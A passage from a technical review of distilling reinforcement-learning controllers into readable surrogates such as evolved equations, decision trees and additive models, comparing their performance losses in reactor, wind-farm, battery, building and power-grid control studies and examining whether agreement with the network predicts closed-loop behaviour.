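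The better performance on the true systems has another likely cause. A neural policy has enough freedom to exploit mistakes in the plant model, and an equation fitted to that policy copies the exploit. A short equation has less room for it. The later cart-pole comparison by Hein and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. A planner that searched for the best actions on the model had a penalty of 1.25 there but 4.20 on the true system. The evolved equations went from 1.88 to 2.71, and a neural policy from 1.83 to 2.83. A linear regulator and a hand-tuned PID controller both ended slightly above 3.0 on the true system. One of the evolved equations was

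$$u=6.98\,\theta+2\,\omega+x+0.94\,v$$

where $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity, and $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity. The search had found an ordinary linear feedback law. It weights the angle 3.5 times as heavily as the angular velocity, while the regulator's ratio is 3.8.

The same method produced a controller for a physical cart-pole from about 17,000 recorded steps of a person driving the cart with a game pad. The controller balanced the pole on its first attempt. But its equation divides by 0.65 plus the angular velocity eight steps earlier, so it outputs an enormous force whenever that velocity is close to −0.65. An engineer who reads the equation can spot this and limit the output or remove the term.

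### A polymerisation reactor

*Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (Hein and Labisch, 2021) applied the method to a standard test problem in chemical engineering. The reactor turns a batch of monomer into polymer. The controller first has to heat the reactor but soon has to cool it, because the reaction releases heat. Normally, a PID controller receives a constant temperature setpoint and overshoots it.

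For safety and to win acceptance, Hein and Labisch left the PID controller in place and evolved an equation that changes its setpoint. They ran 100 simulated batches, changing the setpoint once at a random time in each, and trained a recurrent neural network on the results. They then evolved 500 equations for 100 generations on that network and chose one with advice from process experts. With temperatures in kelvin, it is

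$$\hat T = T_{30} - 2T + 2S - 6.47$$

where $S$ is the temperature the operator wants, $T$ is the present temperature, $T_{30}$ is the temperature 30 seconds ago and $\hat T$ is the setpoint passed to the PID controller, limited to between 352 and 365 K. The terms are easier to interpret in another order:

$$\hat T = S + (S-T) - (T-T_{30}) - 6.47$$

The equation adds the current error to the desired temperature, then subtracts the rise over the last 30 seconds and a constant of about 6.5 K. Apart from the constant, it is a PD controller placed on top of the existing loop.

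Because of its constant, the equation gives 351.5 K when the operator wants 358 K and the reactor is already steady at 358 K. The limit raises this to 352 K. A value below the target makes sense while the reaction is releasing heat and the PID controller tends to let the reactor get too hot. If the reaction releases little heat, the same constant could keep the reactor too cold. An engineer can see this risk in the equation and test for it before using a different recipe.

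In simulation, the equation reduced the temperature deviation by 33.5% at a desired temperature of 358 K, 37.7% at 362 K and 30.1% at 365 K. At 352 K the reduction was only 0.3%, because the setpoint could not go any lower to provide more cooling. Hein and Labisch compared the equation only with the default PID controller at a constant setpoint, not with a retuned PID controller or a neural policy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement needed learning. They programmed the equation in a few lines of the control system's own language, so it is at least easy to install.

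### PID loops inside the learner

Other designs keep the PID formula and let a network choose its gains. Control-informed reinforcement learning, which Bloor and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a PID layer to the end of a neural policy. The network sets the gains according to the state of the plant, and the PID formula turns the error into an action. In simulations of a stirred tank reactor, this method tracked setpoints better than both an ordinary neural policy and a PID controller with fixed gains. Brandner and Lucia use a network for plants that follow an operating recipe, a sequence of steps, for each batch. The network sets the parameters of both the recipe and the simple controllers that carry it out.

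These designs build in the engineer's knowledge and restrict what the network can do, but they are only partly readable. Suppose the tank's display shows a proportional gain of 40 now and 90 ten minutes later. An engineer can work out the valve opening at either moment, but not why the gain changed, because the gain schedule, the rule that links the state to the gains, is as opaque as any other neural policy. The schedule also matters for safety, because a loop that is stable at each of two fixed gains can become unstable when the gain keeps switching between them.

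Gu's PI controller for the Industrial Benchmark avoids this problem because the gains taken from the trained agent stay constant. Fixed gains can't adapt to changing conditions, so this works only where one set is good enough. Where the gains must change, an engineer could fit a small tree to the network's gain schedule, but that would also be distillation.

### What a trained network still offers

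Supporters of distillation can reply that a network makes it much easier to search for a controller with a high return. An episode's return is one number for hundreds of actions. A network supplies a target action in every state, so a search can score each candidate without running the plant. Verma and colleagues' search found no program for their harder race track until they gave it a network to imitate.

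A network also shows what performance is possible. On the lunar lander, SYMPOL's tree scored −57, the best of any readable tree in its comparison, and only the network's score of 241 makes clear how poor that was. Dhebar and colleagues' re-tuned four-split tree averaged 231 on the same task, although its splits test equations rather than single measurements. A readable tree can outscore the network, however, as SYMPOL's did in the maze with lava.

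The direct methods use neural networks too. DTPO and SYMPOL train one to estimate the value of each state, and genetic programming uses one as its plant model. Engineers can discard these networks after training, since neither kind controls the plant.

PotholeWorld is therefore an argument against copying a network's actions, but not against using what the network has learned about their value. In the invented example, Q-values would show that lane 1 loses only 1 point per stretch compared with the best choice, while hitting a pothole loses 10. Adding up those losses, as Li and colleagues do when they fit a tree to advantages, gives 10 for lane 1 and 40 for lane 2. As long as their extra penalty for disagreeing with the network is small, a one-leaf tree distilled this way would choose lane 1, even though the network never does.

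## How much performance is lost in energy and building control

The losses described so far come mostly from games and simulated exercises. Verma and colleagues' racing program was 13% to 45% slower than its network, while several cart-pole trees lost nothing. Energy and building studies are a better guide to what an operator would lose, because many use recorded prices, weather or demand and compare the result with a controller that sites already use. The losses they report still range from a few per cent to more than the network's entire gain, and almost all were measured in simulation.

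### A wind farm that trades on grid imbalance

Bruninx and colleagues used data from Norther, a 370 MW wind farm off the Belgian coast. In their set-up, the farm sells its forecast output a day ahead, then settles the difference between what it sold and what it delivered every 15 minutes. The settlement price is usually high when the grid is short of power, so extra output earns money, but it can fall below zero when the grid has too much. At −€100 per MWh, the farm pays €1,000 if it delivers 10 MWh more than it sold and receives the same amount if it delivers 10 MWh less.

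The farm can therefore cut its costs by turning the turbines down at the right moments, which also helps the grid. But nobody knows the final price until the quarter-hour is over, and a farm this large affects that price. If it cuts output too far, it turns the surplus into a shortage and has to pay a penalty instead of receiving a payment.

The network receives five numbers each minute: the latest published price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's accumulated surplus or shortfall in the current quarter-hour, an estimate of its forecast error, and the minute. It then sets how far the farm's output should be above or below the schedule, on a continuous scale. Bruninx and colleagues trained it on data from January 2022 to mid-2023 and tested it on the last six months of 2023.

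### Adding up curves

Their surrogate is an explainable boosting machine, which computes the action as a sum of curves:

$$\hat a=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(z_i)+\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}(z_i,z_j)$$

$\beta_0$ is a constant and the $z_i$ are the inputs. Each $f_i$ is a curve that depends on one input, and each $f_{i,j}$ is a surface that depends on two. The tank's law, $u=50+40e-60v$, already has this form, with two straight lines and no surfaces. An explainable boosting machine fits the shape of each curve to the data instead of requiring a straight line. The software takes the inputs in turn, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining error, and adds a small fraction of that tree to the input's curve. It repeats this cycle many times.

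An engineer can plot every curve as a line and every surface as a heat map. Each action is the sum of their values, so the engineer can also see how much each one contributed. In one example, the model set the farm's output 35.2 MW below its schedule. The largest contribution came from a price estimate between −€150 and −€200 per MWh. Other terms partly offset this reduction, including one for a grid surplus that was only moderate.

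Both the price curve and the network cut output more sharply when the estimated price was between −€150 and −€200 than at prices on either side. Bruninx and colleagues had expected the response to grow as prices fell. In the records, they found that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate was in that range. They guess that other traders use fixed thresholds just below the range and have not reacted yet.

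The full model had five curves and ten surfaces, one for every pair of inputs. Bruninx and colleagues then removed terms that a market expert could not justify to the grid operator or the farm's owner. For example, one curve raised the output whenever the farm had already delivered more than its schedule. This makes sense if the farm has been following a deliberate strategy, but if the surplus came from a bad wind forecast, the curve would add to the surplus regardless of what the grid needed. They replaced the curve with a surface that also depends on the forecast error. The expert version has one curve, for the price, and six surfaces.

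### Weighting the fit by money

Value-oriented distillation multiplies each squared error in the basic distillation formula by a weight, giving $\omega(g_i)\,(\hat a_i-a_i)^2$, so that an error of 10 MW can count for more in one quarter-hour than in another. The weight depends on $g_i$, the return that followed the action, which here is the settlement payment for that quarter-hour. The payment alone makes a poor weight, because some periods lose money under any controller. If the wind drops below the forecast while the price is high, the farm has to pay for the energy it can't produce. For the expert model, Bruninx and colleagues therefore used the network's extra profit over a simple price rule. They capped the outliers, scaled the values to between −1 and 1, and applied an exponential so that every weight stayed positive.

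VIPER gives large weights to states where a wrong action would do the most harm. The weights used here are large in periods when the network did better than the simple rule. They are a rougher guide to where the choice of action matters, because a period can be very profitable across a wide range of setpoints. They do, however, reduce the influence of periods when the network did badly, which an operator would not want to copy.

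### What the wind farm lost

The industry often uses controllers like the simple rule. It runs the farm at full available power when the price estimate is above €230 per MWh, turns it down to the minimum when the estimate is below −€186, and otherwise follows the schedule. The table gives the average cost in euros per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour.

| Policy | Cost | Cut in cost | R² against the network |
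|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – | – |
| Price threshold | 1.47 | 54% | – |
| Decision tree, depth 2 | 1.21 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% | 0.45 |
| Additive model, expert terms | 0.63 | 80% | 0.57 |
| Additive model, expert terms, weighted by value | 0.58 | 82% | 0.57 |
| Additive model, all terms | 0.36 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Network | 0.21 | 93% | – |

Imitating the network with the full additive model cost €0.15. Restricting the model to terms that an expert could defend cost another €0.27, and the weighting recovered €0.05. Most of the loss therefore came from Bruninx and colleagues' choice to keep only terms that could be justified. The full model was already transparent in that anyone could plot all fifteen terms. Its better result suggests that some of the terms they removed contained real information that nobody could explain.

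For a 370 MW farm, the gap of €0.37 between the network and the 82% model comes to about €4.8 million a year, if the half-year average holds. The same model would save about €11.5 million a year compared with the price threshold. An operator who refuses to run a black box would care more about the second figure.

The average does not seem to leave out rare, very high costs. The most expensive 5% of periods cost at least €16.24 each under the 82% model and €15.90 under the network, and the worst period cost slightly less under the model.

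Readability explains only part of the low R² of 0.57. LightGBM, a black-box method that combines many decision trees, reached only 0.72 when Bruninx and colleagues fitted it to the same network. They did not report LightGBM's operating cost.

Nobody has run any of these policies on the wind farm. The simulation uses the farm's measurements and the Belgian operator's actual price formula, so it accounts for the farm's effect on the price. But it uses historical records for the rest of the grid, so other traders probably cannot respond to the farm as they would in a real market.

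### Soft trees for home batteries and heat pumps

A soft decision tree sends each state down both branches at once, in proportions that depend on how far the state is from the threshold. The share that goes left is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta x-\phi)}}$$

where $\beta$ holds a weight for each input and $\phi$ sets the threshold. Suppose a soft tree for the tank has one split at 2.0 m, with a valve opening of 60% below it and 40% above. With a steepness of 10 per metre, a level of 1.9 m sends 73% of the state to the low side, and the valve opens to 54.6%. The output changes smoothly with the weights and thresholds, so software can train all of them together by gradient descent, as it would a network. This is why such trees are also called differentiable.

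A tree that blends all its leaves is hard to read, so after training, engineers usually keep only the most heavily weighted input at each split and turn the soft threshold into a yes-or-no test. The valve in the example then opens to 60%, but the tree loses some accuracy because it no longer blends its leaves.

Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2024), in *Distill2Explain*, distilled a neural network that controls a home battery into decision trees of depth two and three. They simulated a Belgian household with solar panels, using real demand and hourly market prices. The network chose among five charging levels based on the price, the battery's charge, the household's demand and the solar output. They trained the trees to match a sharpened ranking of the network's Q-values, the approach that had worked for Rusu and colleagues on Breakout.

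The trees cost about 5% more to run than the network on average, and did 20–25% better than a rule like the ones built into home batteries. That rule uses as much of the household's own solar power as possible, which is a weak strategy when prices change every hour. Some of the trees' improvement over the rule probably comes from responding to the price at all.

Training was unreliable. With an artificial day-and-night tariff, three of the five runs produced good trees. Gokhale and colleagues suspect that a small change near the top of a tree disrupts everything below it. They also say the method still needs a pilot in real homes.

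Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, tackle the instability by training one split at a time:

1. Train the top split on all the recorded states, then divide the states between its two branches.
2. Find the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the network's.
3. Replace that leaf with a new split, trained only on the states that reach it.
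4. Repeat until the tree has the permitted number of splits.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues used a simulated heat pump with five power levels. The network's inputs were the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. They fitted trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 splits to two months of data and tested them on 14 other days. Earlier splits never change as a tree grows, and branches stay short where the network's behaviour is simple.

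With enough splits, the uneven trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size. Van Puyvelde and colleagues show the results only as box plots, so they give no exact figure for the loss. They also did not compare the network or the trees with an ordinary thermostat. A comparison with ordinary decision trees would have been useful too, since standard software also grows those one split at a time.

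Soft trees did badly on the wind farm, where the action is continuous. At depth three, Bruninx and colleagues' soft tree reached an R² of 0.56 when it blended its leaves but only 0.27 when it used the most likely leaf, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary tree.

### Heating and cooling

An older study, *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024), is often cited as a case where the surrogate beat its teacher. It distilled a tree for a simulated five-zone building from a planner rather than a policy network. The planner used a learned model of the building's temperatures to try 1,000 random sequences of thermostat settings over the next 20 time steps, then applied the first setting of the best sequence.

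Such a planner can make very different choices under the same conditions. At one moment, with the weather fixed, it had a more than 10% chance each of picking 15 °C and 22 °C, the lowest and highest heating settings it used. An and colleagues ran it repeatedly in each state, recorded its most frequent choice, and fitted a decision tree to those choices. They took the states from historical data and added a little random noise, because covering all possible conditions evenly would have taken about 444 hours of computing.

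Over a simulated January, the tree used 149.6 kWh less energy than the building's default controller in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh less in Tucson. CLUE, the best earlier planner, saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. An and colleagues report that the tree saved 68.4% more energy than CLUE, which is the average of 15% in Pittsburgh and 121% in Tucson, where the savings were small. The tree's total savings across the two cities were 37% higher than CLUE's. Comfort improved by 14.8% on average.

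An and colleagues also checked every leaf against two rules: if a room is too warm, the setting must be below the room's temperature, and if it is too cold, the setting must be above it. The Pittsburgh tree passed. The Tucson tree broke the second rule in 88 places, and they corrected each with a hand-written rule that set it to the middle of the comfort range. For rooms that were already comfortable, they estimated a 95% chance of staying so. That estimate covers only one time step, so the chance of staying comfortable all day could be much lower.

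The trees had 1,199 and 3,291 nodes, far too many to read. Smaller trees may have performed as well, because performance stopped improving after about 100 recorded decisions, and a tree fitted to 100 decisions can have at most 100 leaves.

*Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis* (Razzano, Brandi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a neural network and replaces it with a short set of 22 rules. The network ran the central air-handling unit of a simulated office in Turin. It set the temperature of the chilled water, the opening of the chiller valve and the position of the damper that lets in outside air. The rules come from three decision trees, one for each of these settings. One rule sets the chilled water to 11 °C if the supply air is below 13 °C and the damper to the core zone is more than 68% open.

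The results were compared with two published control sequences from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. The last column shows the total amount by which room temperatures were outside 23 to 25 °C.

| Controller | Electricity in July (kWh) | Temperature violations (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 2006 | 1,179 | 9.9 |
| ASHRAE Guideline 36 | 1,146 | 14.8 |
| Network | 938 | 0.6 |
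| Trees | 967 | 4.1 |

The trees used only 3% more electricity than the network, but their temperature violations were almost seven times as large, so most of the loss was in temperature control. They still beat both standard sequences on both measures. Razzano and colleagues fitted the trees to the network's behaviour in July and tested them on the same simulated July, with perfect forecasts of the outdoor temperature, so the trees would probably perform worse in a new summer.

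### Two cases where the trees failed

Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, used measurements from a campus building with solar panels and a battery. Compared with the existing controller, their best network earned €568 more on the test data, and a tree of depth five distilled from that network earned €29 more. They conclude that the trees cannot replace the network.

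Part of the loss came from simplifying the network's actions. The network could choose any current between −60 and +60 amperes, but Butt and colleagues reduced its actions to "charge", "discharge" and "idle" before fitting the tree. They also fitted a tree to the existing controller, and that tree never chose "idle" and lost €1,420 compared with the controller it imitated. The coarse actions therefore probably caused large losses whichever controller the tree copied.

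Stobert, Ranzau and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, had a worse result on a simulated factory energy system with six units, including a boiler, a heat pump and a chiller. Over the year that provided the training data, the conventional rules cost 31,648 units and the network 25,322. Trees limited to a depth of ten cost more than 220,000. Trees without a limit, which reached depths of around 40, still cost about 150,000. (These units measure the reward, so they do not translate directly into an energy bill.)

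The same procedure worked when the teacher was the conventional controller, so the software was not at fault. Stobert and colleagues then fitted separate trees for each unit and each month. In six of the twelve months these trees matched the network's cost exactly. When tested on a different year, their cost was about seven times the network's. The trees had overfitted to particular months, and the procedure had not trained them to recover from their own errors.

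DAgger addresses that problem, but few building studies use it. *Robust Sequence Policy Distillation with Dataset Aggregation for Deployable Multi-Objective HVAC Control* (Nkashama, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does use it, and also penalises abrupt changes in the action. However, its surrogate is another neural network, so the method makes the controller smoother but not readable.

### Water, wastewater and chemical plants

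Very few cases come from these industries. No published study appears to have distilled a trained network for a water or chemical plant into a readable controller and then reported how much worse the plant runs. In wastewater treatment, researchers have fitted decision trees to a learned controller so that engineers can audit it, but this does not test how well the trees themselves would control the plant.

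The reactor studies are related but do not measure how much performance a reinforcement-learning controller loses when it is distilled. Mitrai's tree imitated a model predictive controller, and Hein and Labisch evolved their equation without copying a network. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) and Brandner and Lucia's work use no surrogate. It would be unwise to assume that a reactor loses as little as a home battery, because a reactor that runs a few degrees too hot can spoil a batch or become dangerous.

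### Why the losses vary so much

The studies are easier to compare if the loss is expressed as a share of the network's improvement over the baseline. If operating costs are 100 with the baseline, 80 with the network and 85 with the surrogate, the surrogate loses 5 of the 20 points the network saved, or 25%, and keeps 75%.

| Study | Baseline | Share of the network's gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bruninx and colleagues, 82% model | No control | 88% |
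| Bruninx and colleagues, 82% model | Price threshold | 71% |
| Razzano and colleagues, electricity only | ASHRAE 2006 | 88% |
| Gokhale and colleagues | Self-consumption rule | About 85% |
| Butt and colleagues | Existing controller | 5% |
| Stobert and colleagues | Conventional rules | None; costs rose more than fourfold |

The first two rows describe the same model in the same six months. A weak baseline makes the network's gain look larger and the surrogate's loss look smaller. Against a strong baseline, the network may have no gain for the surrogate to lose. Razzano and colleagues' network used 18% less electricity than Guideline 36, but *Comparison study of high-performance rule-based HVAC control* (2022) found reinforcement learning and Guideline 36 about equal in energy and comfort in simulated Chicago weather. If Guideline 36 performs as well as a network in a particular building,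 the owner doesn't need a network or a surrogate.

The loss also depends on whether the action is discrete or continuous. The home battery's network already chose among five fixed levels, so the tree's fixed outputs caused no loss. On the wind farm, the action was continuous but a tree of depth three could output only eight setpoints, and the additive models all did better.

Surrogates with four or five inputs generally did well, while the two failures involved 21 and 22 inputs. But Razzano and colleagues' network had 25 inputs and their trees lost little performance on electricity, so the number of inputs a policy relies on may matter more than the number it receives. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution*, removed more than 70% of the sensors from an existing heating and ventilation controller, and the reduced model still acted much like the original. Stieger had no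 access to the building or a simulation of it, so the effect on energy and comfort is unknown.

The loss also depends on how good the network was. Butt and colleagues trained several kinds, and one of them did €21 worse than the existing controller. Compared with that network, a tree that gains €29 would have looked like an improvement. Their best network may also have done well by chance, because its profit fell from €568 to €32.50 when they retrained it without the humidity reading, which should matter little for controlling a battery. An and colleagues' tree did well partly because its teacher network was erratic, and in one power-grid study the surrogate outperformed its network.

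### What a plant trial would need

*Multi-zone field study of rule extraction control* (Bursill, O'Brien and Beausoleil-Morrison, 2020) is the closest thing to a field result, though its rules came from a model predictive controller, not a network. Razzano and colleagues describe what appears to be the same work, in 27 rooms of an institutional building. In the cooling season, the predictive controller saved 42% of the energy and the extracted rules saved 27%. In the heating season, the predictive controller saved 18% and the rules saved 33%. It is hard to see why rules copied from the predictive controller would save more than it did, unless the weather or the rooms differed between the tests.

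To settle the question, a trial would therefore have to switch one plant at random between the network, the surrogate, and a properly tuned version of the existing controller. The wind farm suits this well because it cannot store power and its account resets every quarter-hour, so engineers could pick a controller at random for each period. Suppose costs vary from period to period with a standard deviation of €10 per megawatt, roughly what the middle 90% of the network's results imply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of €0.37, the farm would need about 11,000 periods with the network and as many with the surrogate, which would take eight months in total. The occasional period that costs nearly €200 would lengthen the trial, as would testing the existing controller.

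A building's walls hold heat from one day to the next, so each controller would have to run for perhaps a week at a time, with the first day or two left out of the comparison. The trial should cover both a summer and a winter not used in the fitting. It should record comfort, valve movements and every manual override as well as energy, because Razzano and colleagues' trees nearly matched their network on electricity but did much worse on temperature.

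## Whether agreement with the network predicts behaviour in the loop

A trial like that takes months, whereas an engineer can compute fidelity from a recording in minutes. If fidelity predicted how well a surrogate runs the plant, many trials would be unnecessary. The evidence is mixed. On the wind farm, Bruninx and colleagues' additive models had an $R^2$ of only about 0.6 but still kept most of the network's savings. Bastani and colleagues proved that ranking two policies by their number of mismatches can put the worse one first.

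### Four measures and the states behind them

When a controller picks from a list of actions, exact agreement is the share of states in which the surrogate picks the network's first choice. Top-k agreement is more lenient and accepts any of the $k$ actions that the network ranks highest. For a continuous action, engineers use the mean squared error or $R^2$, which compares the squared error with how much the network's own action varies:

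$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the surrogate copies the network perfectly. An $R^2$ of 0 means it matches the network no better than always outputting the network's average action $\bar a$ would, and a negative $R^2$ means it does worse than that.

None of these definitions fixes the set of states, and researchers choose differently:

- **Exact and top-k agreement.** Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, used only states in which at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit. de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, measured exact agreement on days that their rule-based experts had completed, so their data contain no failed days.
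- **Mean squared error.** Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, computed it on test data. For training, they clustered the states the network had visited and sampled around each cluster's centre, so that common states would not dominate.
- **$R^2$.** Bruninx and colleagues' figures apparently come from the six months they set aside for testing. Al-Tamari and Kadour compared their tree with the network on recorded states. They name both $R^2$ and the mean squared error as measures but print no values for either.

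In most of these cases the states come from the teacher's runs. The surrogate may meet quite different ones once it takes over.

### A tree that always agrees on direction

Let $x$ be how far the tank's level is above its 2.0 m setpoint, in metres. One step later the error is

$$x'=x+u+d$$

where $u$ is the change the valve makes and $d$ is the change from anything else, such as extra inflow. The network uses $u=-0.5x$, which removes half the error at each step. The surrogate is a tree with two leaves, $-0.5$ when $x$ is above 0 and $+0.5$ otherwise. A least-squares fit gives exactly this tree if the recorded levels are spread evenly over a tank 4 m high.

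The two policies push the level in the same direction at every $x$ except zero, so sorting the actions into "raise" and "lower" would show almost perfect agreement. The $R^2$ depends on the range of levels used to compute it. It is 0.75 over the whole tank, 0 within 1 m of the setpoint, and −6 within 0.5 m, where a well-run tank spends nearly all its time.

The table shows the error $x$ when each policy runs the tank from 0.25 m above the setpoint.

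| Step | Network, no extra inflow | Tree, no extra inflow | Network, inflow 0.6 | Tree, inflow 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.25 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.20 | overflow |

Without extra inflow, the level settles at the setpoint under the network, but under the tree it alternates indefinitely between 0.25 m above and 0.25 m below. The valve has to chatter to sustain this repeating pattern, which control engineers call a limit cycle.

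With a steady inflow of 0.6 m per step, the level under the network settles 1.2 m above the setpoint, where the network's action exactly cancels the inflow. The offset remains because the network has no integral term. The tree can remove at most 0.5 m per step, so under its control the level keeps rising by 0.1 m per step until the tank overflows. For the first nine steps, however, the tree holds the level closer to the setpoint than the network does, so a short test would favour the tree.

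More leaves help up to a point. A four-leaf tree fitted to the same data has an $R^2$ of 0.94 and can handle an inflow of 0.6. At 0.8 it fails in the same way, whereas under the network the level settles at 1.6 m. An engineer could not work out that limit from the $R^2$, but would find it immediately by comparing the largest action each policy can take.

### Errors that grow

Ross and colleagues' bound on imitation errors counts the steps on which the surrogate disagrees with its teacher. With a continuous valve the two almost never match exactly, so engineers use squared error instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a small squared error can be far more misleading than a small number of disagreements. For some control tasks, the surrogate's error when it controls the plant is larger than its error on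 the teacher's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the teacher is smooth and the plant is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves.

The proof uses two plants that cannot be distinguished from the recordings. The teacher for each plant would destabilise the other plant, so any surrogate that imitates well risks destabilising one of them. In a simulation of such a plant, doing nothing eventually performed better than every learned policy.

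The theorem covers smooth surrogates, such as linear laws and many equations, fitted to a fixed recording by someone who doesn't know the plant's dynamics. It doesn't cover a tree with fixed actions, which isn't smooth, though the tank example shows that trees have their own problems. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary fitting works if the teacher keeps the plant stable and its recorded states are spread widely enough. That is a good reason to disturb the network while recording it, as Al-Tamari and Kadour did.

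Experiments show milder versions of the problem. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues distilled networks for nine simulated tasks into trees with linear formulas in the leaves, and compared them with three other kinds of surrogate. A lower mean squared error did not always bring a higher return. They attribute this to small deviations that compound over time.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of test more directly, using published results for self-driving systems tested both ways. Of seven systems, the one whose planned path was closest to the recorded path scored second worst when it drove in simulation. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, although the seven pairs they list give −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

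Offline scores that check for collisions, road edges and progress did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But the system ranked third offline came fifth in simulation, where it lost points for driving too slowly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that offline tests also tend to penalise valid alternatives. For example, a surrogate that passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the network disagrees with it but may do no harm.

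An offline measure can predict behaviour in the loop if researchers calibrate it. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) scored 16 robot policies offline on how strongly their actions followed an error in their readings. The score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with success in the loop, and it could predict the success of new policies of the same type. But the policy that looked most robust offline was the most fragile in operation. The researchers needed closed-loop runs to learn whether a high score predicted success or failure.

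### Surrogates running a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled a network that controls a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and loads connect to. Moving a line from one busbar to the other reroutes power and can relieve an overloaded line without cutting off any customers. The network chose among 219 such switching actions.

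They trained the network for 200,000 steps and recorded the stressed states that came up. In each state they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities. They then fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines 100 much larger trees. They tested on 100 new episodes, each lasting three weeks unless the grid failed sooner.

| Controller | Exact agreement | Top-3 agreement | Episodes completed | Mean reward |
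|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | 3 | 1,821 |
| Network | – | – | 37 | 4,530 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 59 | 5,584 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 59 | 5,581 |

The tree and the forest both ran the grid better than the network they imitated. The forest agreed with the network 15 percentage points less often than the tree did, yet it completed just as many episodes. Over the whole test, the tree kept the grid running for 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804. Agreement with the network therefore did not predict that the surrogates would outperform it, or that they would perform almost equally well.

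The totals also don't show some risky moments. In one episode the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows this because it disconnects a line only after three consecutive steps of overload, as Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*. A real grid operator might not accept such an overload.

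### How a surrogate can beat its network

The network was only half trained. When training stopped, its choices were still about as random as an even draw among four actions. Suppose that in some state it picks the best action 60% of the time and each of four worse ones 10% of the time. A tree fitted to many such draws will learn the network's preference without the randomness, and so pick the best action every time.

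Dmitruka and Freivalds give this as one explanation, which implies that the network was still choosing actions at random during the test. They report no run in which it always took its top-ranked action. Such a run would be easy to do and might close much of the gap, which would mean that the improvement had little to do with trees. Their other explanations are that the surrogates trained only on states where decisions matter, and that trees make good use of on-off inputs such as busbar positions.

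The training labels also affect performance. Hassouna and colleagues worked on a larger grid, with 118 substations. Their teacher was a program that simulates every action one step ahead and takes the best. Neural networks trained on the program's choices scored 37.5 and 38.3, about the same as its 37.9. The same two kinds of network scored 40.7 and 43.8 when trained instead on ratings of every action. An extra check against line failures raised the best score to 44.4, 17% above the program's. These networks are not readable, and they test their proposed actions in a simulator before acting, but the comparison isolates the effect of the labels.

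de Jong and colleagues offer a reason why imperfect imitation might even help. Their neural network matched its rule-based experts in 76.4% of test states. It tended to neglect rare actions, and they suspect that common actions lead to grid layouts that hold up in more conditions. On an undamaged grid it completed 96.3% of days, compared with 99.7% and 100% for the two experts and 59.8% for doing nothing.

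Many of the distilled controller's mismatches with the network occurred where two actions suited nearly the same conditions. It matched the network 93% of the time when the most similar recorded state had the same label, and 44% of the time otherwise. But a single bad action sometimes made it fail the whole day. Simulating each action first and rejecting the dangerous ones raised completion to about 99%.

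A surrogate can improve on its network only if the network has faults. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues looked for faults by taking a rule from the surrogate, mirroring it, and using the mirrored rule to override the network in the mirror-image situation. On a double pendulum, this raised the network's return by up to 5%. They left out the single pendulum and mountain car because the networks there were already optimal.

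### A constant action as a yardstick

The network had 219 actions to choose from, but its choices were very concentrated, so an exact agreement of 78.3% is less impressive than it sounds. One leaf near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always picks action 147, which rearranges substation 8.

The tree disagreed with the network in 21.7% of test states. Even if all those disagreements fell in that one leaf, a controller that always picks action 147 would match the network in at least 67.9% of states. By the same arithmetic, its top-3 agreement would be at least 89.5%. Both figures assume that the leaf is as common in the test states, and that it does not split again below the levels Dmitruka and Freivalds drew. If so, the rest of the tree adds at most about 10 points, and the forest, with its 190,628 nodes, agrees with the network less often than this constant controller does.

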